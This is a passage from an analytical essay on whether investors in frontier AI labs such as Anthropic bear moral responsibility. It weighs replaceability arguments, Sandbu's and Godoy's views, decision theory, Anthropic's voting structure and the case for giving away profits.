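An investor shouldn't use Shapley values to decide what to do, because he would repeat the mistake about the miners. If five rescuers could save a hundred people and any four are enough, each rescuer's Shapley value is 20 lives. A fifth rescuer who went by that number would again join the other four and let ten people die. Shapley values are better suited to dividing the cost of repairs after the harm is done.

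### Why Sandbu holds shareholders responsible

In *Stakeholder Duties*, Sandbu (2012) accepts most of what replaceable investors say about their effect, but still holds shareholders responsible. He starts with a burglar who has just left jail and needs money for a crowbar and lock picks. You could lend him the money at interest, or provide it in return for whatever is left of the loot after he has paid himself a wage. Either way, you seem to share responsibility for the burglaries, and Sandbu looks for an explanation of why that would also apply to people who invest in large companies.

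Sandbu doesn't think investors' responsibility for a company's conduct can come from making that conduct possible. No single investor's refusal stops a large company from doing anything, and most trades bring it no money. He also doubts that it comes from investors making the conduct possible as a group. If it did, people who bought BP's shares when it issued them decades ago would be more responsible for its 2010 oil spill than the people who owned the company at the time, which he finds hard to believe. He doesn't think the responsibility comes from profiting, either. Someone who sells insurance against a company's default stands to gain or lose much as a lender does, but we don't hold the seller responsible for what the company does.

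Sandbu's own answer is that a company acts on its shareholders' behalf. The people who set it up gave its managers authority to use their capital without specifying every use. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, a husband leaves the choice of holiday to his wife and is then committed to going wherever she chooses. Later shareholders take the place of those who set the company up. Bondholders only have a contract with the company, so their responsibility is lighter, though Sandbu doesn't claim they have none.

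If Sandbu is right, the market buyer is no less responsible because he paid another shareholder rather than the lab. The lab acts for him as much as for an IPO subscriber with the same number of shares. Amazon would become more responsible when it converted its notes into Anthropic shares, even though the lab had received the money long before. But an early backer who sold his shares before the lab did any harm would bear little responsibility, which seems too generous to someone who helped to start it. Sandbu accepts in a footnote that a first lender does make a borrower's conduct possible if the borrower has no other source of money. The same should be true of a first shareholder, so the early backer still needs to know how many others were willing to fund the lab.

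The argument is weaker where the shareholder has given up control or never wanted it. Most of the shares that the seven technology companies bought from Anthropic carry no vote, so it is less clear that their owners have authorised the managers to do anything. A trader who plans to sell within days may not think of the lab as acting for him. Katz doubts that consumers join a group action by buying a product, and the same doubt applies to buying a share. Sandbu also allows that ignorance and powerlessness can excuse a shareholder. The subscriber could read the company's warnings before she paid, so she can claim only powerlessness as an excuse.

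### Godoy on investors who could act together

In *Sharing Responsibility for Divesting from Fossil Fuels*, Godoy (2017) asks who should act together on a problem that no one can solve alone. He considers Virginia Held's example of strangers who find someone trapped under heavy rubble. They are not an organisation, but they plainly ought to organise themselves for long enough to lift the rubble. This reasoning works for a handful of passers-by, but it is hard to apply to everyone who emits carbon, or to everyone who could buy a share in a frontier lab.

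Godoy looks for a group of manageable size using the work of the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who thought that people share responsibility for an injustice when they are connected to it in similar ways. She asked how much power they have over it, how they benefit from it, what interest they have in ending it, and how easily they can act together. Universities with fossil-fuel shares have much in common on all four points. Godoy doesn't claim that any particular university has to divest, and he accepts that one university's sale would have no measurable effect on the climate.

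A pension fund is in much the same position with its AI shares. It has some power because other funds may notice what it does. Its members benefit from the shares, and many of them will still be alive in 2060, so they have an interest in how AI turns out. Its trustees already meet to make decisions and can easily write to the trustees of other funds. The market buyer has almost no ability to influence or organise other investors.

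Godoy thinks people meet a shared responsibility by working with others to change the conditions that lead to the harm, rather than by avoiding personal involvement in it. The fund would therefore achieve little by selling quietly. But it also can't defend keeping its shares just by saying that someone else would hold them if it sold, because that is a reason to talk to some of those other holders first.

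It is uncertain how far this applies to AI. Godoy relies on the principle that people should give up a benefit linked to harm if they can do so without great sacrifice, and he cites evidence that universities could drop fossil fuels at little cost. A fund that drops some of the largest companies in its index takes a bigger risk. He also admits that he has not worked out how shared responsibility operates without a growing movement. More than 500 institutions had joined the movement against fossil fuels by the end of 2015, and no campaign to keep money from frontier labs appears to have attracted nearly as many. Members of the fossil fuel movement also agreed that burning coal does harm, while pension trustees may disagree about whether a given lab makes the world safer.

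### Choosing a policy for everyone like you

The replaceability defence holds everyone else's choices fixed and changes only the investor's own. Some decision theorists think this can be a mistake. If two copies of the same computer program each have to decide whether to fund a lab, they will decide alike, so neither should treat the other's choice as fixed. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which extends this idea, each of us should choose as if choosing for everyone whose reasoning works the same way as ours. If the next investor in line were a copy of the early backer, he would refuse whenever the early backer did, so the defence would fail.

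Tallinn had this theory in mind when he conceded that the criticism of his investments was fair from a policy standpoint. He cited Wei Dai's refusal to invest in Anthropic as an example of such reasoning, but Dai replied that he had not relied on it. Dai's best guess is that human decisions are linked very little in this way, because people differ in their risk tolerance, ethics and views on AI safety. He suspects that if someone worked out the mathematics, the group whose decisions move with any one person's would be tiny, perhaps just copies of that person in other possible universes.

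Tallinn answered that he uses the term loosely, to think about policies rather than single acts, and that he and Dai plausibly belong to the same group. But both men worried about AI and had the chance to invest in Anthropic's first round, and they made opposite choices, which is evidence against a close link between their decisions.

Another participant pointed out that someone who refuses because of FDT can expect, at most, that other people who believe in it will decide the same way. The venture capital firms that Tallinn thinks would have replaced him presumably don't believe in it. So even if all the worried investors decided alike, the firms would still have offered to invest, but they would have had more money to replace. If like-minded people supplied half of a $124 million round, the others would have to double their investment, compared with an increase of about 9% if only the early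 backer dropped out. At an r of 0.8 the lab would be $12.4 million short instead of $2 million, and r would probably be lower for so large a sum.

We can also read the appeal to policy as a moral test that doesn't require people's decisions to be linked. The investor asks what would happen if everyone like him did the same. As with Glover's question about everyone doing it, the answer depends on how we describe the policy. "People who fear AI fund AI labs" sounds reckless, but the policy sounds beneficial if we add that the labs would get the money anyway and that the investors spend their profits on safety. Parfit saw the same difficulty, since someone who is sure that his contribution changes nothing can be happy for everyone in that position to act as he does.

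A critic therefore has to show that the policy changes something when a whole group follows it, either because the money becomes harder to replace or because the lab loses all its respected investors at once. Tallinn says his policy is correlated with those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of AI. People who share friends and advisers often behave alike, but that doesn't mean the others would have decided differently if he had. One critic says Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. If so, Karnofsky's opinion may have mattered more than any private decision by Tallinn.

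An investor in a small first round can ask the other investors whether they would drop out if he did, so he doesn't need decision theory to work that out. If three of them say they would, he should estimate r for all four stakes together. The early backer could have asked in 2021, but the IPO subscriber could not have asked the thousands of strangers who ordered shares in the same week.

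## Testing the claim to be better than the investor displaced

An investor can also claim that his money made a difference for the better by keeping out a worse investor. This is the "worse replacement" version of the defence. Tallinn has tried it at DeepMind and Anthropic, and has spoken frankly about how it went.

### What Tallinn tried

Tallinn began investing in AI companies because he thought the technology was dangerous. According to Semafor, he was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, a London lab founded in 2010. CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo* quotes him as saying that he invests in AI companies simply to be there and talk to people. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and after that the earlier shareholders' caution hardly mattered.

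He also offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI, where he regularly met Dario Amodei, but he never put money into that lab. When he heard that Amodei was leaving to start a company, he got in touch immediately. He led Anthropic's first round in 2021 and invested again in 2022. CzechCrunch, citing Forbes, puts his total investment at about $60 million. At the offering price his stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he invested. He may not have been hoping for this, since NDTV Profit cites a CNBC report that he didn't expect a profit.

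Sources give different valuations for the lab in 2021. Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) gives $623 million, while NDTV Profit's report gives $461 million. If later share issues diluted the early backer's stake by 90%, the stake is worth about $2.4 billion based on the lower 2021 valuation and $1.8 billion based on the higher one.

Tallinn had doubts from the start. He was glad to see a lab focused on safety, but he thought "this is proliferation", because another competitor could speed up the race. He chose not to take a board seat and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, an AI safety researcher he trusted to represent his worries.

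In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that "Plan A failed". The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just organised the letter asking for a six-month pause, and neither Anthropic nor the other labs he had funded signed it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company has a policy of not signing petitions. Tallinn still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious lab he had seen, and said it had held back its chatbot over safety concerns. But he wasn't sure that Anthropic, or anyone else, should be doing such dangerous work. He wanted governments to limit the computing power that companies could use to train new models.

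By 2025 he was defending his investments on the grounds that he spends the proceeds on AI safety. He argued that he gives more when he is richer, and that the world needs his donations most if AI advances quickly. This argument doesn't require him to have any influence over a lab. Even if a venture capital firm would have behaved exactly as he did as a shareholder, the world is better off with his investment if he spends the profits on safety and the firm would not have.

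### What has to be true

An investor who says he kept out someone worse is making four claims:

1. His money displaced another investor's money and did not just add to the lab's total.
2. The displaced investor would have acted worse.
3. The difference between them could affect the lab, or at least the use of the profits.
4. The displaced money did no equal harm elsewhere.

An investor's claim to be better than the one he displaced applies only to the part of his money that replaced someone else's. At a replacement rate (r) of 0.8, the early backer's $10 million displaced $8 million and added $2 million. However careful he is, he has to justify the added $2 million in some other way.

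The early backer also needs to know whom he displaced. If Anthropic's founders wanted to limit the influence of venture capital, as Tallinn thinks, they would probably have tried other sympathetic investors before a venture capital firm. The backer may therefore have displaced someone just as worried about AI as he was.

Even if a venture capital firm would have invested instead, it might not have behaved worse. Tallinn says that, outside AI, he can't remember anyone worrying that a start-up would do more harm than good. He thinks this is the main reason venture capitalists tend to dismiss the danger from AI. That is some evidence that they would have cared less about safety. But an investor who cares only about profit may still want careful testing if he thinks an accident would ruin the company.

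Finding out what the displaced investor did next is harder still. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, examines the same problem in choosing a job. The person who would otherwise have taken a job takes another one, which displaces someone else, and so on. Todd calls this the "Iteration Effect". A simple analysis leaves it out, because it compares the worker only with the first person displaced.

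Suppose the early backer keeps a careless firm out of Anthropic, and the firm invests in a rival lab instead. If similar firms already dominate the rival's board, one more may change very little there, so the displacement did some good. If the rival had a cautious board and the new firm gets the deciding seat, the early backer has only moved the problem to the rival. He can't trace every effect that follows, but he can at least find out where the firm he displaced invested next.

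The careers charity 80,000 Hours helped to popularise the replaceability argument, but its *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) warned people choosing careers against relying on a quick version of it. The charity had come to think that anyone using the argument to claim a low impact needs a much more detailed analysis. It also thought that people who suit a job well probably aren't easy to replace. For the same reason, a lab may find it hard to replace an investor who understands its work.

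### What a shareholder's vote can change

FTX's investment in Anthropic is a useful test of the claim that keeping out a bad investor protects a lab. Bankman-Fried's company put in $500 million, far more than Tallinn did, and then collapsed amid fraud. It was a very unsuitable owner for a company that might endanger the world, but its shares carried no votes, so it could not have used them to change how the lab was run.

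Someone who had bought those shares to keep FTX out would therefore have protected Anthropic from very little, at least in terms of votes. He would also have had no votes to use to improve the lab. He might still have done some good by keeping the profits away from FTX.

Anthropic now has five classes of shares. The table combines the terms in its registration statement with the number of board seats reported by The Tech Portal.

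| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public buyers and many earlier investors | One vote per share |
| N | Mainly large business partners | None, except where the law requires it |
| F | A company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the vote on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

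Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its public mission. Ordinary shareholders have no say over the four directors its trustees elect. They can vote on the other three, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders' 50.1% of the vote also applies to those elections and to shareholder proposals generally.

The IPO subscriber's 12,000 shares give her roughly one vote in two million. If every other holder of ordinary shares agreed with her, they would have 49.9% of the vote, and the founders could still outvote them. According to figures in Financial Express, the founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options, so outside investors have even less than 49.9%.

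A disagreement among the founders wouldn't help her much. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* explains that any four of the seven can decide how their company casts its entire 50.1% of the vote, so the other three can't cast their part differently. The prospectus warns buyers of Class A shares that they can't change the outcome "regardless of how they vote".

Broccardo, Hart and Zingales's case for voting instead of selling therefore doesn't apply here, because no ordinary shareholder can cast the deciding vote. A scrupulous shareholder can still ask questions in public or support a proposal that will lose. If ordinary shareholders cast 80% of their votes for a proposal demanding independent testing, it would still fail with about 40% of the total vote, but the founders would have to explain why they had ignored most of their investors.

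The founders' power may not last forever. KSL reports that once most of them have left and their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, so shareholders will only be able to replace directors slowly. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company more or less indefinitely, and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust will take over once enough founders leave, but that it looks more like a body for good governance than for AI safety.

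UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that the company expects this structure to limit the influence of both large and small investors. That may frustrate shareholders who want more safety testing, but it also stops careless shareholders from using their votes to reduce it. Since careless people couldn't control the lab by buying ordinary shares, no one needs to buy those shares to stop them from controlling it.

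The early backer may have had more influence, because the trust didn't exist in 2021. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. The later steps depended on time passing or on how much money the lab had raised. An investor's money could therefore have helped the trust reach a majority sooner, but so could money from the careless firm he displaced.

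A founder may also listen to an investor who has no votes, especially one who was there at the start. This influence is hard to show. Tallinn said publicly that he wanted a pause, and he did not get one at Anthropic. The delay of Anthropic's chatbot is better evidence of caution, but Tallinn doesn't claim to have caused it, and the founders, who had left OpenAI over safety, may have needed no prompting. An early backer who claims influence should be able to name a decision the lab changed after he objected, and explain why it would not have changed otherwise.

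### Whether giving away the profits is enough

An investor with no influence can still do good with the profits. The philosopher William MacAskill (2013) defends a similar idea about work in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*. He imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week at a charity. If the next applicant would have saved nine, she adds only one. If Sophie instead takes a lucrative job and gives away most of her pay, she adds nearly all of what her donations achieve, because the person she beat to that job would probably have given very little.

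MacAskill then argues that it is often better to earn money for charity in a controversial career than to earn less in an innocent one. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at an oil company. Carbon emissions harm everyone slightly, but another engineer would have caused just as much harm in her place. If she gives her pay to good causes, nobody is worse off and some people are better off, so even the people most at risk from climate change should want her to take the job.

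This fits a frontier lab fairly well if the main danger is a catastrophe that threatens everyone, because safety research protects the same people the lab endangers. It fits less well if the lab's products help criminals rob particular people. MacAskill considers a similar case, in which Sophie speculates on wheat and harms different poor people than her replacement would have. He thinks her speculation can still be right if she does less harm than her replacement, or if she does much more good than harm and the harm is only a side effect.

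He doesn't extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man. Investors will disagree about whether funding a frontier lab belongs in that category. It looks merely controversial because it is legal and many people think it does good. But someone who believes that a lab has a serious chance of killing everyone can't easily class funding it with speculating on wheat.

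The engineer also fills a single job, so the oil company has the same number of engineers whether or not she takes it. An investor with an r below 1 leaves the lab with more money than it would have had. To offset that, he needs enough profit to pay for the harm:

profit needed = stake × (1 − r) × c / (fraction given away × value left after the delay)

Here c is the number of dollars of safety research needed to undo the harm from each extra dollar the lab receives. Nobody knows c, but suppose it is 20. If r was 0.8, the early backer's $10 million gave the lab an extra $2 million, and undoing the harm would take $40 million of research.

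He invested in 2021 and may have to wait until 2027 to sell. Money that arrives late may be less useful. If a donation loses 10% of its value for each year of delay, a dollar given after six years is worth about 53 cents. If he gives away half his profit, he needs a profit of $40 million / (0.5 × 0.53), or about $150 million, which is 15 times his stake.

| Change to the example | Profit needed, as a multiple of the stake |
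|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| r is 0.95 instead of 0.8 | 4 |
| He gives away a tenth of his profit instead of half | 75 |
| He waits ten years instead of six | 23 |
| Undoing the harm from each dollar takes $200 instead of $20 | 150 |
| He could have given the $10 million to safety research in 2021 | 19 |

The early backer's gain, more than 170 times his money on either valuation, would justify the investment in every row. But if he gives away only a tenth and the harm costs $200 a dollar to undo, he needs a gain of about 750 times. He also couldn't have known in 2021 how well the lab would do. If he had seen a 5% chance of a 200-fold gain and nothing otherwise, his expected gain would have been about tenfold, too little to justify the investment in the first row.

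The IPO subscriber's gain is much smaller. At an r of 0.95 she gave the lab $50,000, and with c at 20 it would take $1 million of research to undo the harm. Her first-day profit of about $171,000 would pay for roughly a sixth of that, even if she gave it all away immediately. The pension fund can't use this argument, because its trustees have to spend the profits on pensions.

Early investors also have to wait for their money. The Tech Portal reports that most existing shareholders agreed not to sell for up to 180 days after the listing, or up to 365 days if they own more than 0.5% of the company. The early backer owns less than 0.5%, but Forbes puts Tallinn's stake at 1.15%, so he may have to wait until November 2027. Tallinn has said that his policy doesn't work well if powerful AI arrives very soon, because he can't quickly turn start-up shares into donations.

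He has given a lot of money in the meantime. The grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which he does part of his giving, rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says about half of his philanthropy isn't on that list. His giving makes it easier to believe he will give away profits from Anthropic too, but it doesn't show that the grants will reduce the danger. He says the people who choose the grants often debate whether a project would do good or harm.

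A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre raises a broader objection to earning money this way. It quotes a man called Allen, who says he spent over three decades on Wall Street, as saying that the people who packaged mortgages into securities would have to donate more than they had ever made to undo the damage. That may be true of the industry as a whole but not of one replaceable person in it, whose own effect could be small. But the post also points out that a donor can feel wholly responsible for his gifts but only partly responsible for harm that many others also caused. An investor can avoid this mistake by counting, for both his donations and his investment, only what would not have happened without him.

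### Integrity and conflicts of interest

Someone who fears AI may feel that helping to fund it would betray his commitments, as Williams's George felt about working on chemical weapons. MacAskill replies that integrity can sometimes require an unpleasant job. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm but did it to support Karl Marx, and MacAskill thinks he showed more integrity than if he had refused. If an investor's deepest commitment is to protecting people from AI, funding a lab and giving away the profits might serve that commitment better than staying out.

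The comparison with Engels works only if the investment doesn't defeat its own purpose. Engels's work at one firm was unlikely to save capitalism, but an investor in a frontier lab may be helping to build what he fears. If he is wrong about r, or about the effect of his money, he will have weakened the cause he meant to support.

MacAskill's other example, Oskar Schindler, is even less like an investor. Schindler made munitions for the Nazis, used the money to save 1,200 Jews, and deliberately ran his factories less efficiently than another manager would have. An investor who plans to give away his profits wants the lab to succeed, because a lab that slows down may leave him with less to give.

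This creates a conflict of interest. Suppose Tallinn's stake is worth $15.6 billion, and a charity asks him to fund a campaign for a law that would reduce Anthropic's value by 20%. If the campaign succeeds, he loses about $3.1 billion, and he may have meant most of that money for other safety work. He could oppose the law with a clear conscience, believing that he was protecting his future grants. When Wei Dai refused to invest, he had a related worry that a stake would bias what he thought and said about Anthropic.

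Owning shares hasn't stopped Tallinn from speaking out. In 2023, when he already had a large stake, he called for limits on computing power that could have cost him money. But his stake is worth far more now, and an investor with less experience of disagreeing with founders might find it harder to do the same.

MacAskill worries that people in lucrative careers will lose their ideals and keep the money. He suggests that they announce their plans publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or sign a deed that legally binds them to give. An investor could do the same before he buys any shares. A deed would stop him from keeping the money, but he might still favour grants that don't threaten the lab. To prevent that, he would have to let people with no stake in the lab choose the grants.

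Anthropic uses a similar safeguard for its own oversight. It describes the members of its trust as independent of its managers and investors, with no equity and no share in its profits. If a financial stake is a good reason to keep someone off the trust, it is also a reason to be wary of relying on a shareholder to keep the lab honest.

### A tax on careless money or another competitor

Some defenders of Anthropic think investing in a careful lab takes money away from careless ones. In an online debate about Amazon's investment, one of them argued that Amazon would otherwise have put billions into a company with no interest in making AI safe. On this view, Anthropic taxes commercial interest in AI and spends the revenue on safety. His rough guess was that the tax rate was 50%.

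Another participant replied that without Anthropic, probably no other company would have come close to competing with OpenAI, so Amazon would have had nowhere to put the money. Anthropic's founders had been largely responsible for OpenAI's success in building bigger models, and few other people could have done the same. The defender asked why a new company couldn't have hired such people from the leading labs. A critic said that xAI and Inflection did start up, but thought they might never have done so if Anthropic hadn't intensified the race. The defender thought they would have started anyway after ChatGPT came out.

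Their disagreement depends largely on how much of the money would have gone to other frontier labs. Suppose Anthropic spent half of Amazon's $8 billion on safety and half on making its models more powerful, while a careless lab would have spent everything on more powerful models. If all $8 billion would otherwise have gone to the careless lab, Amazon's investment cut spending on more powerful models from $8 billion to $4 billion. If only a quarter would have gone there, the investment raised that spending from $2 billion to $4 billion, although it also paid for $4 billion of safety work.

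The tax rate matters just as much. At 10%, Anthropic would have spent $7.2 billion of the money on more powerful models, so it would have added to the race unless more than 90% of the money would have gone to other labs anyway. A rate of 50% is hard to reconcile with the company's later plans. The Tech Portal reports that nearly all of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments is for computing and infrastructure. Some of that capacity will support safety research, but probably far less than half.

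Neither side's argument is easy to apply to a single investor. If venture capital firms would have funded Anthropic anyway, as Tallinn believes, he didn't cause the lab to exist, so he can't be credited with the burden it places on careless investors or blamed for adding a competitor. If the lab did depend on him, he can claim some of the credit, but he also has to answer for the added competition.

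An investor can avoid part of this problem by separating his money from his conduct. He can say another investor would have supplied the same $10 million but would not have argued for more testing. That position is consistent, but it means he can't answer every criticism by saying he was replaceable. If he says his choice of director made the lab more careful, he also has to answer for that director's mistakes. And if he got his place by promising to speak up about safety, he can be blamed for keeping quiet, even if the investor he displaced would have kept quiet too.
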